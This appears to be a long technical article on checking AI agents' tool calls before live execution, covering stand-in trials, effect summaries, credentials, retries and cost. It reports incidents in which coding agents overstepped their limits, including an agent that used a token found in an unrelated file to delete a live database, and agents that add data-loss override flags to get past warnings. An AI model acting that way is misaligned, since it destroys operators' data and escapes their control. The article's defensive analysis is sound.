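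Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a monitor that records changes to the page and cancels the planned action if it finds any. The agent failed in all 14 test cases without the monitor, but in none with it, even in ten runs of each. Warning the agent about page updates in the prompt made no measurable difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning.

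The monitor prevents wrong actions but doesn't complete the task, and harmless changes such as a new advertisement can trigger it. It also can't detect a price that changed on the server but not yet on the page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. ETags already make this possible for services that support them. Both studies concern gaps of seconds, whereas a request that waits for a person's approval may be minutes or hours old.

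### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, the assistant can't write some requests in full until earlier ones have run. Suppose a customer receives a broken lamp. The assistant creates a replacement order, uses the order number it gets back to book a courier, and then emails the customer the tracking number from that booking.

The gate could check the whole plan once, on a copy of the order database with a stub for the courier. This would show the plan's combined effect before any live calls were made, but the order and tracking numbers would be made up. The stored requests therefore need placeholders, such as "tracking number from step 2", which the gate fills in from the live replies. If the model rewrote the email instead, the gate would send text it hadn't checked. The real courier may also refuse the address after the replacement order has been created, and a single check can't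 predict this.

Checking each step just before its live call avoids the invented values and starts every trial from the current state, but the assistant may find out at the last step that the task can't be finished. The gate must also track the whole sequence, because acceptable steps can add up to a forbidden result, as in the medical evacuation example. Kekatos and colleagues cite research in which attacks spread over a sequence of tool calls succeeded against leading models more than 90% of the time.

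For many tasks, the best compromise is to check the whole plan on a stand-in, carry out the reversible steps, and stop before the first irreversible one to check again with the real values. In the lamp example, the gate would stop before the email. If the courier had refused the address, the assistant could cancel the replacement order before the customer heard about it. The second check should follow quickly because a reversible step may not stay reversible. For example, the order is harder to cancel once the warehouse has packed the lamp.

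It also makes sense to move irreversible steps, such as payments, deletions and messages, as late in a plan as the task allows. If a supplier demands payment before it confirms a delivery date, for example, the operator has only the check of the whole plan to rely on when paying.

### Where the gate sits and who holds the credentials

These checks don't help if the agent can call the live system directly. Kekatos and colleagues place their monitor between the planning agent and the software that executes its calls, so it receives the actual call even if an attacker has misled the agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points companies that deploy agents to established infrastructure controls, including isolated environments and access rights limited to what the task needs. An instruction in the prompt can't replace these controls, because the model may not follow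 it.

The UT Austin lecture illustrates this with an incident from July 2025. A coding agent on the development platform Replit erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. One credential gave access to both the development and live databases. To stop the agent, a gate in front of the live database would have needed a credential that the agent didn't have.

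As with the Kubernetes previews, the gate should hold the live credentials, and the agent should hold only the stand-in's credentials. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says that many developers instead let their coding agents act without confirmation and with the developer's full permissions. Such an agent can read the developer's saved passwords and keys. If it finds a working token, it can bypass the gate, as an agent did at the software company PocketOS.

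If the gate's rules are in the project folder, a coding agent could change them while trying to fix an unrelated error. The gate should run under a separate account, with its rules, stored requests and approvals kept where the agent can't change them. Each live credential should cover only the actions the gate is meant to perform. The shop's gate needs to cancel orders and issue refunds, but it doesn't need to delete the order table.

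### When the live call times out

A trial can be repeated freely, but a live refund that times out may already have reached the customer. An idempotency key makes it safe to try again if the service supports one:

1. The gate creates a unique key for each refund and stores it with the approved request.
2. It sends the refund and the key to the payment company.
3. The payment company carries out the refund and saves the result under that key.
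4. If no reply arrives, the gate sends the same refund with the same key.
5. If the payment company already has a result under that key, it returns that result without paying again. Otherwise it makes the refund.

The key must belong to the approved refund, not the attempt, because the payment company would treat a new key on the second attempt as a new refund. The gate should also handle the retry itself. If the assistant saw the timeout and wrote the request again, the gate would treat it as new and give it a new key. A hash of the request alone wouldn't be a good key, because identical refunds would share it. If a customer returned two identical cups in separate parcels, the payment company would make only one of the two refunds owed.

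Idempotency keys can conflict with version checks. Suppose the first call cancelled an order and raised its version from 1 to 2, but the reply got lost. The retry still specifies version 1, so the order service rejects it as out of date, even though the gate's first call made the only change. The service should look up the key first and compare versions only if the key is new. A single-use approval needs a similar exception, so that a retry counts as part of the same use.

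Services often delete keys after a day or so, and a retry after that may issue the refund twice. If the key has expired or the service doesn't accept one, the gate should look for the refund in the payment company's records before trying again. If the records don't show whether the refund went through, a person should decide whether to retry.

### When a person should see the effect summary

A person can't usefully approve every request, so the operator has to decide which ones to hold back. The UT Austin lecture suggests these defaults:

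| Effect of the request | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Inspecting a log | Run automatically |
| Reversible, private to the agent | Editing a working copy | Run automatically and keep a record of the changes |
| Reversible, visible to others | Creating a draft | Run and notify someone |
| Consequential outside the system | Sending an email, publishing grades | One person approves the exact request |
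| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies |

Other guidance sets a similar threshold. OWASP (2025) lists tool misuse and privilege abuse among the ten main risks for agentic applications. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP guidance, recommends previews before execution and explicit approval for high-impact or irreversible actions. It rates financial actions, deletions and external communication as high risk. LatticeFlow AI's control framework adds system configuration changes to this list and recommends giving approvers enough context to make an informed decision.

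By any of these standards, a person should approve the 48 cancellations, because they trigger refunds and emails. The summary might look like this, with invented amounts:

```
Cancel 48 orders placed 28 September to 4 October

Instruction:    "Cancel last week's duplicate orders"
Match:          48 of 48 are on the duplicates list
Originals:      all 48 still open
Refunds:        €2,316.40 in total, largest €189.00
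Emails:         48 cancellation notices
Can't be undone: emails; refunds only with the customer's help
Not tested:     the payment company's response
Valid until:    10:15, or until one of the 96 orders changes
```

The summary should include the user's instruction so that the approver can compare it with the effect. The total and the largest refund are more useful than 48 separate lines, though the full list should be one click away. Without the line about what the trial didn't test, an approver may assume that the trial covered everything.

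The gate should build the summary from the trial's output and the live records. If the assistant wrote the summary, it might describe what it meant to do, and for the original faulty request it would probably have written "cancel the duplicates". The request expires if the manager doesn't answer before the approval period ends. The lecture warns against treating an approver's unavailability as permission.

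After the live call, the gate should record what happened and compare it with the summary. The lecture calls this record a receipt and recommends checking it against the live system, because the agent's own report isn't evidence. If the summary predicted 48 refunds and the payment company's records show 47, the shop can find the missing refund that morning instead of waiting for the customer to complain.

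## Errors that a clean run does not reveal

A live call can still do damage after a gate has run the request against a carefully built stand-in, read the result correctly and made the call a moment later. Sometimes the trial was accurate, but nobody compared its outcome with what the user wanted. In other cases, the live system behaves differently from the stand-in. The table sorts these false passes by cause.

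| Cause | Example | Stand-ins affected |
|---|---|---|
| The request is valid but not what the user meant | "Raise the price by 5%" becomes a rise of €5 | All, because each carries out the request as written |
| The action takes effect in the wrong place without an error | An edit to row 17 of a price list, after a colleague has inserted a row above it | All, if the gate reads only signs of error |
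| The stand-in lacks a fact about the live system | A setting that exists in the test container but not on the server | Copies, emulators, stubs and language models; previews inside the live system much less |
| The outcome depends on load, timing, chance or data volume | A search that is quick on a small copy and slow on the full database | All, but stubs and simulators most |

### Valid requests that the user did not mean

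Suppose a manager asks the shop's assistant to raise the price of a €40 lamp by 5%, and the assistant raises it by €5. The trial changes one product, as expected, and returns no error. The new price is €45 instead of €42, and no general rule about prices would forbid that. A more accurate copy of the database wouldn't help, because it would produce the same €45.

Such faults are common in the configuration files that language models write. *Doc2CI* (2026) examined files that tell a build service how to test and release a program, and found 560 faults in 385 of them. Misinterpretations, such as wrong values and misread tasks, made up 36.1% of the faults. Only 12.9% would have stopped the service from reading or accepting the file. Larger models more often failed by writing files that were valid but wrong.

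Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, measured more directly how often valid output fails to match what the user intended. They had language models write Terraform configurations, tested them on an AWS emulator, and then checked them against a specification of the user's request. With the best reference material, 75.3% passed the technical checks and 62.6% passed both, so roughly one valid configuration in six didn't meet the specification. As the reference material improved, technical correctness kept rising after the match with the user's intent had stopped improving. If newer models develop in the same way, a gate that checks only for errors will catch a shrinking share of the remaining faults.

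*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap in templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for setting up cloud services. After up to 25 rounds of correction, some with a person's help, each of the six models produced a deployable template for more than 90% of the tasks. But in a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the final templates contained all the resources and settings that an engineer had listed as required. The models are now old, and the instructions were often ambiguous, so some of the templates that lacked required items may have been reasonable interpretations.

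The remedy is to write down the expected effects before the trial, in enough detail that the result could contradict them. For the lamp, these would be one product, no change except to the price, and a new price of €42. Here the gate can calculate the price from the instruction. Other tasks need a person to work out the expected effects, which takes time. Zhang, Pan and colleagues limited this work by checking only 51 of their 153 tasks this way. The shop might write full expectations for price changes, refunds and deletions, and rely on general limits for the rest.

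### Actions that fail silently

An agent can also understand the instruction and still change the wrong thing. Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, he first specified the intended result. He then expressed the edit in several formats, changed the file's indentation or shifted its lines, applied the edit and compared the file with the intended result. The shifts imitate a file changing after the agent has read it.

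| How the edit finds its place | Correct after the file changed | Wrong, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old text exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old text, accepting similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Quotes the surrounding lines (a "diff") | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The remaining edits failed cleanly, so an agent could have reread the file and tried again. Edits that replaced a whole function by name went wrong silently in 12.7% of cases even when nobody had changed the file, because some files contained two functions with the same name. When edits accepted similar text, the silent failure rate rose from 2.3% to 39% if one edit changed several places at once.

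A no-load run that checks only for error signals would pass nearly all the faulty line-number edits. If the gate tries the edit on a current copy of the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines, the program reports success, and the first five tests of the parsing procedure find nothing. If the copy dates from before the shift, the trial changes the correct lines and only the live edit goes wrong. The effect summary can reveal the fault on a current copy, but only if the gate compares the text of the changed lines with the text the agent meant to replace, because the number of changed lines would be right.

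Althoubi's remedy is to refuse any edit whose target is uncertain. His program looks for the quoted text in the file and accepts an exact match only if there is just one. It accepts a similar passage only if the similarity is at least 90% and the next-best candidate is clearly worse. In 8,320 trials, it made one silent error. But it correctly applied only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the method that accepts any similar text. Most of the difference was due to refusals, which leave the file intact but require the agent to try again.

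The same idea applies outside code. A request to change "row 17" of a price list should also name the product expected in that row. An update to a customer's address can include the old address as a condition, so that it changes nothing if the record belongs to someone else. The gate would then detect that zero rows changed instead of one.

### When a static check does better than a run

For edits like these, checking the quoted text is better than a trial that looks only for errors, and it requires no execution. A static check can also reject a list of commands before any of them run. If the ninth of ten commands contains a typing error, a trial carries out the first eight before it stops. Where the operator has no accurate substitute for the live system, or can't be sure that a trial wouldn't affect it, a static check may be the only safe check.

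Althoubi's results for shell commands show which static checks can be trusted in this way. He took 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of examples and deliberately broke commands to make four equally large groups of invalid ones. His verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands overall, including every one with faulty syntax or a nonexistent program, but only 91.6% of those with an invalid option, whether long or short.

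The option check also caused all 198 false alarms, which affected 10.0% of the valid commands. The verifier identifies a program's options from its help text, and it missed some. For example, the search program grep accepts both `--color` and `--colour`, but a verifier that had found only the American spelling would reject the British one. Running the command would show that the option is valid. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands for faulty syntax or a missing program, but only warning about unknown options. When the verifier ignored one particularly ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. The number of errors caught could not have fallen, however, because none of the broken commands contained an option of that type.

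A run is also better at finding missing values. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), seven models each wrote 510 configurations, and 413 of those that passed Terraform's static validation then failed at the plan stage. Of these 413, 346 required a value that nobody had supplied. Many of the 346 might have worked if the researchers had provided a file of values, so they weren't all faulty. Still, passing validation was a poor guide to whether a configuration would produce a plan. GPT-5.4 had the highest validation rate, at 85.3%, but only 73.1% of its valid configurations produced a plan. CodeLlama 13B, a much smaller model, wrote only 132 valid configurations, but 124 of them produced a plan.

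Althoubi's rates don't measure how often agents make these errors. He created the faults himself, tested on one Linux computer, and checked only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a language model, all of which were valid. The 99.1% risk applies to line-number edits made after the lines have shifted, and how often lines shift will vary between projects.

### Facts missing from the stand-in

A trial can give the wrong result because of one missing setting. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) describes a script that deletes old build files from a folder. The script is supposed to get the folder's location from an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read. A world model predicts the script's effect as if the variable were set, as it would be on GitHub's build servers. On the agent's computer the variable is not set, and the script deletes the system's own programs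 instead.

A container could produce the same false pass if its builder had set the variable. In Bash, the line `set -u` at the start of a script stops the script when it uses an unset variable. The gate can add this line to both the trial and the live call, but a few correct scripts that rely on unset variables will then fail.

Software versions cause similar trouble. The program du, which reports how much disk space files take up, gained the short option `-A` in version 9.10 of its package. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a model trained before that release may reject the option, ignore it or guess its meaning. If the container has the new version and the server has the old one, a command that uses `-A` passes the trial but fails on the live server. If the versions are reversed, the gate blocks a valid command.

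The gate's copy of the database may also be missing records. To save space, the shop might include only the last 12 months of data. A request to delete a former supplier would then pass the gate without affecting any invoices. The live database still holds the supplier's older invoices, and depending on its settings, it would either reject the deletion or delete those invoices too.

Even a stand-in built to imitate a service can behave differently from it. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, sent the same calls to five storage and database services from Microsoft and Amazon and to the emulators that developers use in their place. The emulators behaved differently for 94 of the 255 operations tested (37%). Microsoft's emulator accepted an upload that the real service rejected because of a malformed header, so a gate relying on that emulator would wrongly pass the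 request. LocalStack, an emulator of Amazon's services, refused a valid request. The researchers also ran the test suites of ten software projects on both the emulators and the real services. Some tests gave different results in five of the projects, including 78% of the tests that used the cloud in one project.

Nekrasov and colleagues used LocalStack for their technical checks, so AWS itself might have refused some of the configurations that passed. Mazhar and colleagues covered only basic behaviour and deliberately left out performance and fault handling, where an emulator on one computer is bound to differ more from a live system.

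Previews and rollbacks inside the live system largely avoid the problem because they use the current data and software. The problem is greatest with language-model simulators like Gecko. Imgrund and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately mislead learned simulators used as checks.

Fresher copies of the data help, but the rest of the environment must match too. Before each trial, the gate can compare software versions, environment variable names and database structure on both sides, and return no verdict if any differ. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that sends a test to the real cloud service only if the test uses an operation known to behave differently in the emulator. A gate could follow the same rule, using a separate test account.

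Comparing each effect summary with the live result can reveal differences the operator didn't anticipate. If the gate stores these comparisons, the operator can see which interfaces the stand-in predicts badly and require a person's approval for those. But it takes many comparisons to justify trusting the stand-in. Even if 300 live calls all matched their predictions, the true error rate could still be about 1%, and the operator would learn little about kinds of request that weren't among them.

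### Deployments that fail after a clean check

The best evidence of how often a request passes a check and then fails comes from cloud services, though most published figures are for requests that passed a static check rather than a preview. Such failures happen partly because cloud providers enforce many rules that their customers' tools don't contain. On Microsoft Azure, for example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. A configuration that puts them in different regions can look valid until Azure rejects it.

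Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, built a program called Zodiac to find such rules. It looked for patterns in public Terraform configurations, tested each suspected rule by deploying one configuration that followed it and a similar one that broke it, and produced 510 rules. The researchers ran Terraform's static validation on about 500 of the rule-breaking configurations. Terraform flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for unrelated syntax problems, and identified the violation in only about 4%.

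The stage at which the deployments failed is a better guide to what a plan would have missed:

- 14.84% failed in Terraform's own checks or when it compared the configuration with the existing resources.
- 74.94% failed when Terraform asked Azure to create something.
- 7.79% failed while Terraform was waiting for Azure to finish.
- 2.43% appeared to succeed, but the result was wrong, typically because one new resource had overridden another.

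A plan sends no requests to create anything, so it would presumably have missed the last three groups, about 85% of the failures. The researchers had constructed these configurations to fail, so this isn't the failure rate of ordinary plans. They found violations of their rules in 85 of about 4,200 public projects, or 2.0%. They also found four faulty examples in the official documentation for using Terraform with Azure, so experts make these mistakes too.

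Zhang, Pan and colleagues report a much higher figure. Of the model-generated CloudFormation templates that had passed a linter, a program that checks a file against known rules, 42.7% failed when deployed on AWS. The most frequent error was again a missing value, often the name of a network or login key that the user was apparently expected to have already. The researchers used an empty account, so some of these templates might have worked in a company's account. Templates from other sources also failed. While building their benchmark, the researchers collected 465 templates from AWS's samples and public projects that passed the linter, and only 200 remained after deployment tests.

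A CloudFormation change set previews what an update would add, modify or delete. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update. CloudFormation now checks for some common causes of failure while creating the change set, including invalid settings, name conflicts and exceeded quotas, but conditions that arise during the update can still make it fail. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* adds that these checks don't support many resource types, including encryption keys and security groups, which control network access. For those types, the absence of a validation error is little evidence that the update will succeed, so a gate's profile should treat it as no verdict.

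A failed deployment can also leave the system half changed. Qiu and colleagues estimate that correcting a single violation could, in the worst case, mean deleting and re-creating resources of about seven types. An operator can reduce this risk by first deploying the configuration in a separate test account with the same quotas and policies, then deleting the test resources. This reveals many of the provider's hidden rules because the provider applies them to the test deployment. It won't reveal conflicts with resources that exist only in the live account. It can also be slow, since creating even one resource can take hours in the worst case.

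### Load, timing, chance and data volume

A trial is usually the only caller using the stand-in. In the shop, a stub might accept 48 refunds in a fraction of a second, while the real payment company accepts ten per second and refuses the rest. Emulators often omit such limits. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which tested banking software on an AWS emulator, notes that the emulator imitates the services' interfaces but not their delays or call limits. Nekrasov and colleagues chose LocalStack partly because it removed such limits, which had slowed their experiments. Removing them was sensible for a benchmark, but in a gate it hides a reason the live call might fail.

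A trial on a small copy of the data can greatly understate how long a request will take on the live system. Suppose a shop has 1.2 million orders and the trial copy contains 1% of them, or 12,000. A search for duplicates takes half a second on the copy. If the time grows in proportion to the number of orders, the live search will take 50 seconds. But if the search compares every order with every other, it will make about 10,000 times as many comparisons and take about 83 minutes. It may also slow down the shop for everyone else while it runs.

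Simulation can't reliably predict how long a live task will take. Imgrund and colleagues note that no method can predict the running time of every program, and that the time also depends on the processor, the network and the computer's other work. A language model may return the correct result of a long calculation without indicating that the real one would take hours. If duration matters, it is better to measure it on a full-size copy with similar hardware, and to set a time limit on the live call too.

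A trial can miss an error that occurs only some of the time, because it shows only one of the possible outcomes. For example, two programs that write to the same record may finish in either order, and only one order may cause an error. If a request fails at random once in 20 runs, a single trial will pass 95% of the time, and even ten trials will all pass about 60% of the time. Repeating the trial on an idle copy may not reveal an error that occurs only when other people are using the system.

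The operator can start small on the live system. The shop's gate could cancel 2 of the 48 orders, compare the new statuses, refunds and emails with the effect summary, then cancel 10 more and finally the other 36. If the payment company refunds the wrong amount, an error caught in the first batch affects two customers instead of 48. The first two orders should differ, for instance one paid by card and one by voucher, because an error may affect only one kind of payment.

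A small batch tests the real service with real data, but it doesn't show how the service behaves at full volume. The gate should increase the batch size gradually, and pause if response times rise or the service starts refusing calls. It can also read the current quotas before it begins. Some requests, such as a change to the structure of the order table, can't be split into batches. For those, the shop could time the change on a full-size copy, make it at night and have someone watch the live system while it runs.

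## What the check prevents and what it costs

A no-load run lets some faulty requests through and stops some sound ones, so its value depends on how the harm it prevents compares with its drawbacks. Four accidents with coding agents help show what a no-load run would have returned. They can't show how often the check prevents accidents, because prevented accidents are rarely reported.

### PocketOS

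On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use for testing.
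2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` call containing the token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway's software deleted the live database without asking for confirmation, along with the backups on the same volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

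On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The rental companies spent a weekend without their records, and reports differ on how much data PocketOS eventually got back. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months. That matches Crane's first account, which he wrote before Railway had found another copy. Good Morning America (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of learning about the loss, which the chief executive confirmed. Abdelwahab writes for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS has all its data again,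 and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine's version seems out of date, though the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

A trial that checked only for signs of error would have passed the call, because the call was well formed, the volume existed, and the token had permission to delete it. *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a later post by alfer-svg on Railway's support forum, reports that `volumeDelete` returns `true`. A faithful stub would have given the same normal reply.

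The gate would have needed an effect summary. The forum post also shows that Railway's tools list a volume's environment, so a gate could have looked this up without changing anything. Its summary might have read:

```
Delete 1 volume (3d2c42fb-...)

Environment:     production
Task:            staging only, no deletions requested
Also deletes:    all backups stored on this volume
Can't be undone: deletions through the API are immediate
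```

The environment and the unrequested deletion would each have failed the parsing procedure's last test. For the line about backups, someone would have had to build Railway's rule into the gate, because the rule is in Railway's documentation but not in the request.

The agent's explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's account of its reasons may be wrong, but the gate can check for this mistake. The gate should list every environment that uses a volume, because a summary that stopped at the first match might show only "staging".

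None of this would have helped if the gate had covered only the agent's official Railway tool, because the agent called Railway directly from the command line with a token it had found. Abdelwahab points out that Railway already offered staged changes, which list modifications before they take effect, but the agent used an older route without them. Cursor's written rules against destructive commands didn't stop the agent either.

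### A planning command that wiped the live database

On 28 July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal website. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) both rely on the developer's account. The developer had given the agent unrestricted access to the Supabase-hosted database and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure.

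The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages migrations, which are changes to a database's structure. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma need a disposable stand-in called a shadow database. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that Prisma wipes the shadow database, then replays all earlier migrations in it to work out what the real database should look like. Many hosting companies don't let Prisma create a shadow database automatically, so the developer has to supply the address of one.

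The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma then wiped all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

The agent had confused the stand-in with the live system, so the planning step did the damage. Antipov repeats the usual, sensible advice to use dry runs and preview changes, but the command that wiped the database looked like a preview. Prisma introduced the command, `prisma migrate diff`, as a "read-only command" that writes nothing to the database it examines. This is true of the databases being compared, but not of the shadow database. A gate that sorted commands by name would have let this one through without a trial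 run.

The result of a trial would have depended on where it ran:

- In a container with access to the live database, the trial would have wiped it, just as the agent did.
- In a container with no network connection, the command would have failed to reach the database. The gate would have returned no verdict, and the live database would have survived.
- On an isolated copy of the live database, with the address changed to match, the command would have succeeded. The effect summary would have shown 22 tables losing their contents, which nobody had asked for.

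The gate could have used a simpler static check, comparing the shadow address with a list of live addresses and refusing a match. Prisma's documentation warns that giving both databases the same address may delete all the data. People can make this mistake without an AI agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, a user describes running the same command with the live address and losing every table, with no automatic backup.

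Prisma has since removed the address option from the command. In version 7, users can still set the shadow address in a configuration file, where a gate that reads only the command wouldn't find it. According to Madden, version 8 no longer uses a shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database.

### Replit and the 87 dropped tables

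According to Madden, the Replit agent that erased live records in July 2025 did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system.

Whatever command the agent used, it would probably have run without error on a copy of the database, and the effect summary would have listed the deleted records. No changes are expected during a freeze, so a gate should fail any request whose summary lists one. But when no changes are allowed, a trial is almost unnecessary, because a read-only login would have prevented the deletion with less effort and no need to predict what the command would do.

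Madden also mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after someone asked for a change involving one field. A settings file pointed to the live database, and the tool didn't check which database it was about to change. An effect summary would have been very useful here, because 87 dropped tables don't match a request about one field.

The case also shows how a failed trial can lead an agent to a worse request. Some database tools stop before a destructive change if nobody is there to confirm it, and the error message includes the option that skips the warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. Agents often add that option and try again, according to Madden. If a gate sent the error back to the model, the next request might contain the option and pass every error check. The gate should therefore send a person any request that turns off a warning.

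By contrast, Prisma 8's `db update` command does not run operations that would destroy data when nobody is present, and returns a list of them instead. The caller can still use an option to accept them, but that acceptance covers only the operations in the current plan, such as dropping one named column. Madden works for the company that makes the software, so his claim that it prevents such accidents needs independent testing. The narrower permission is still a clear improvement over an option that accepts any loss.

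### How many blocks would be mistaken

If the check blocks 20 sound requests for every faulty one, the people reviewing blocked requests may start to approve them all. The number of false blocks depends on how accurate the check is and how many requests are faulty.

Suppose a gate is as accurate as Gecko's judge was with simulated tools (87.5% of failed solutions recognised and 91.3% of successful ones) and checks 1,000 requests, of which 50 are faulty:

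- It stops 50 × 0.875, or about 44 faulty requests, and lets about 6 through.
- It stops 950 × 0.087, or about 83 sound requests, and lets about 867 through.

Among the released requests, the share of faulty ones falls from 5% to about 0.7%. But about two blocks in three are mistaken. The proportions change considerably with the number of faulty requests:

| Faulty requests in 1,000 | Faulty requests stopped | Sound requests stopped | Mistaken blocks | Faulty share of released requests |
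|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 175 | 70 | 28% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 44 | 83 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 87 | 95% | 0.07% |

As models improve, a larger share of the check's blocks will be mistaken unless the check improves too. Simulated practice already seems to help newer models less. In Zhang and colleagues' airline tasks, GATS raised GPT-4o's success rate from 45.5% to 52%, but GPT-5.5's only from 86% to 88%.

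These calculations are an illustration, not a forecast of accidents, because the number of faulty requests is invented. Zhang and colleagues measured whether a whole task succeeded, not whether a request did harm. The judge may be better or worse at recognising dangerous requests than failed tasks in general.

Retries can weaken the check. If the model keeps sending faulty versions of a request, each one has a 12.5% chance of passing. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes would be 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%. The true figure could be quite different, because the model may correct the fault after the first rejection, or the judge may make the same error every time. A limit on retries is still sensible, particularly for payments and deletions.

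A gate can avoid many of these errors where it has facts to compare. It can count 4,812 orders in the shop and compare the result with 48, or check whether a volume belongs to the live environment, without a language model's judgement. It is better to use that judgement only where no such comparison is possible.

### When the check is worth its cost

A no-load run is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the trials, the delay and the false blocks. For a given kind of request, this means:

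*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Here *p* is the probability that a request is faulty, *d* is the share of faulty requests the gate stops, and *L* is the average loss when a faulty request goes live. *C* is the cost of one trial, including the delay, *f* is the share of sound requests the gate stops, and *B* is the cost of one false block.

Suppose the shop uses a gate with the accuracy of Gecko's judge and 5% of its requests are faulty. A trial costs 5 cents, and a false block costs €2 for a few minutes of staff time. These amounts are invented. The right-hand side is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.087 × 2, or about €0.22 per request.

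| Kind of request | Loss if faulty | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an internal note to an order | €0.50 | €0.02 | €0.22 |
| Cancel a batch of orders, with refunds and emails | €20,000 | €875 | €0.22 |

Checking the note costs about ten times as much as it saves, because someone can simply correct a wrong note. Checking the cancellation would pay for itself even if only one request in about 78,000 were faulty. With these figures, the check is worthwhile for any kind of request in which an error would cost more than about €5.

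False blocks are sometimes much more expensive. If the shop's website is down and the gate blocks the request that would repair it, the delay might cost €500 instead of €2. The check would then be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded about €950. An operator may prefer to have a person on hand during such repairs to review blocked requests immediately.

Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that could close the business. A small company that would not survive losing its customer database should be willing to spend more than the formula's result to prevent that loss.

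*d* depends on both the fault and the gate. For the PocketOS call, a gate that read only error signals would have had a *d* of zero, so no loss, however large, would have justified running it. If the gate had also read the effect summary, *d* might have been close to one for this kind of deletion, provided the agent couldn't bypass the gate.

Checks also vary widely in the time and tokens they use. Althoubi's static verifier takes milliseconds per command, while Gecko with up to three retries adds about ten seconds to a simple task. The overhead is larger for longer tasks. With GATS, GPT-5-mini used 238,200 tokens per airline task instead of 80,300, and GPT-4o used 108,700 instead of 30,200 on BFCL's multi-round tasks. The number of real tool calls changed little, rising from 6.7 to 7.8 in the airline tasks and falling from 7.3 to 6.7 in the BFCL tasks. These figures include the model's further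 attempts, so a gate that ran each request once would probably use fewer tokens.

A ten-second delay matters little when the alternative is waiting for a manager, but it would be annoying for every lookup in a customer chat. The operator can keep the average delay short by letting read requests through and running trials only for requests with serious consequences.

### What other safeguards cover

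*L* in the formula is the loss that remains after other safeguards take effect. If someone can restore a deleted volume with one click, preventing the deletion is worth much less.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Actions outside the task, even if the agent avoids the gate | Misuse of a permission the task needs |
| No-load run | Permitted requests with the wrong effect, before they take effect | Requests that avoid the gate and effects the stand-in doesn't show |
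| Delayed deletion | Deletions that someone notices in time | Overwritten data, payments and messages |
| Backups | Lost data, including losses from hardware failure | Data newer than the last copy, payments and messages |
| Undo | One change, without affecting later work | Changes nobody recorded or others have built on |

Under **least privilege**, each login or token allows only what its task needs. This would have prevented all of these accidents if the agents had had read-only access to the live databases, or none. It can't prevent the shop's faulty request, because an assistant that handles cancellations needs permission to cancel orders.

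Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one of its environments, but concedes that its website made it unclear which to choose. Both agree that Crane's token gave far more access than he needed. He had created it to manage domains, presumably for the live service, so it should have been limited to domain changes. A token limited only to the live environment might still have been able to delete that service's volume.

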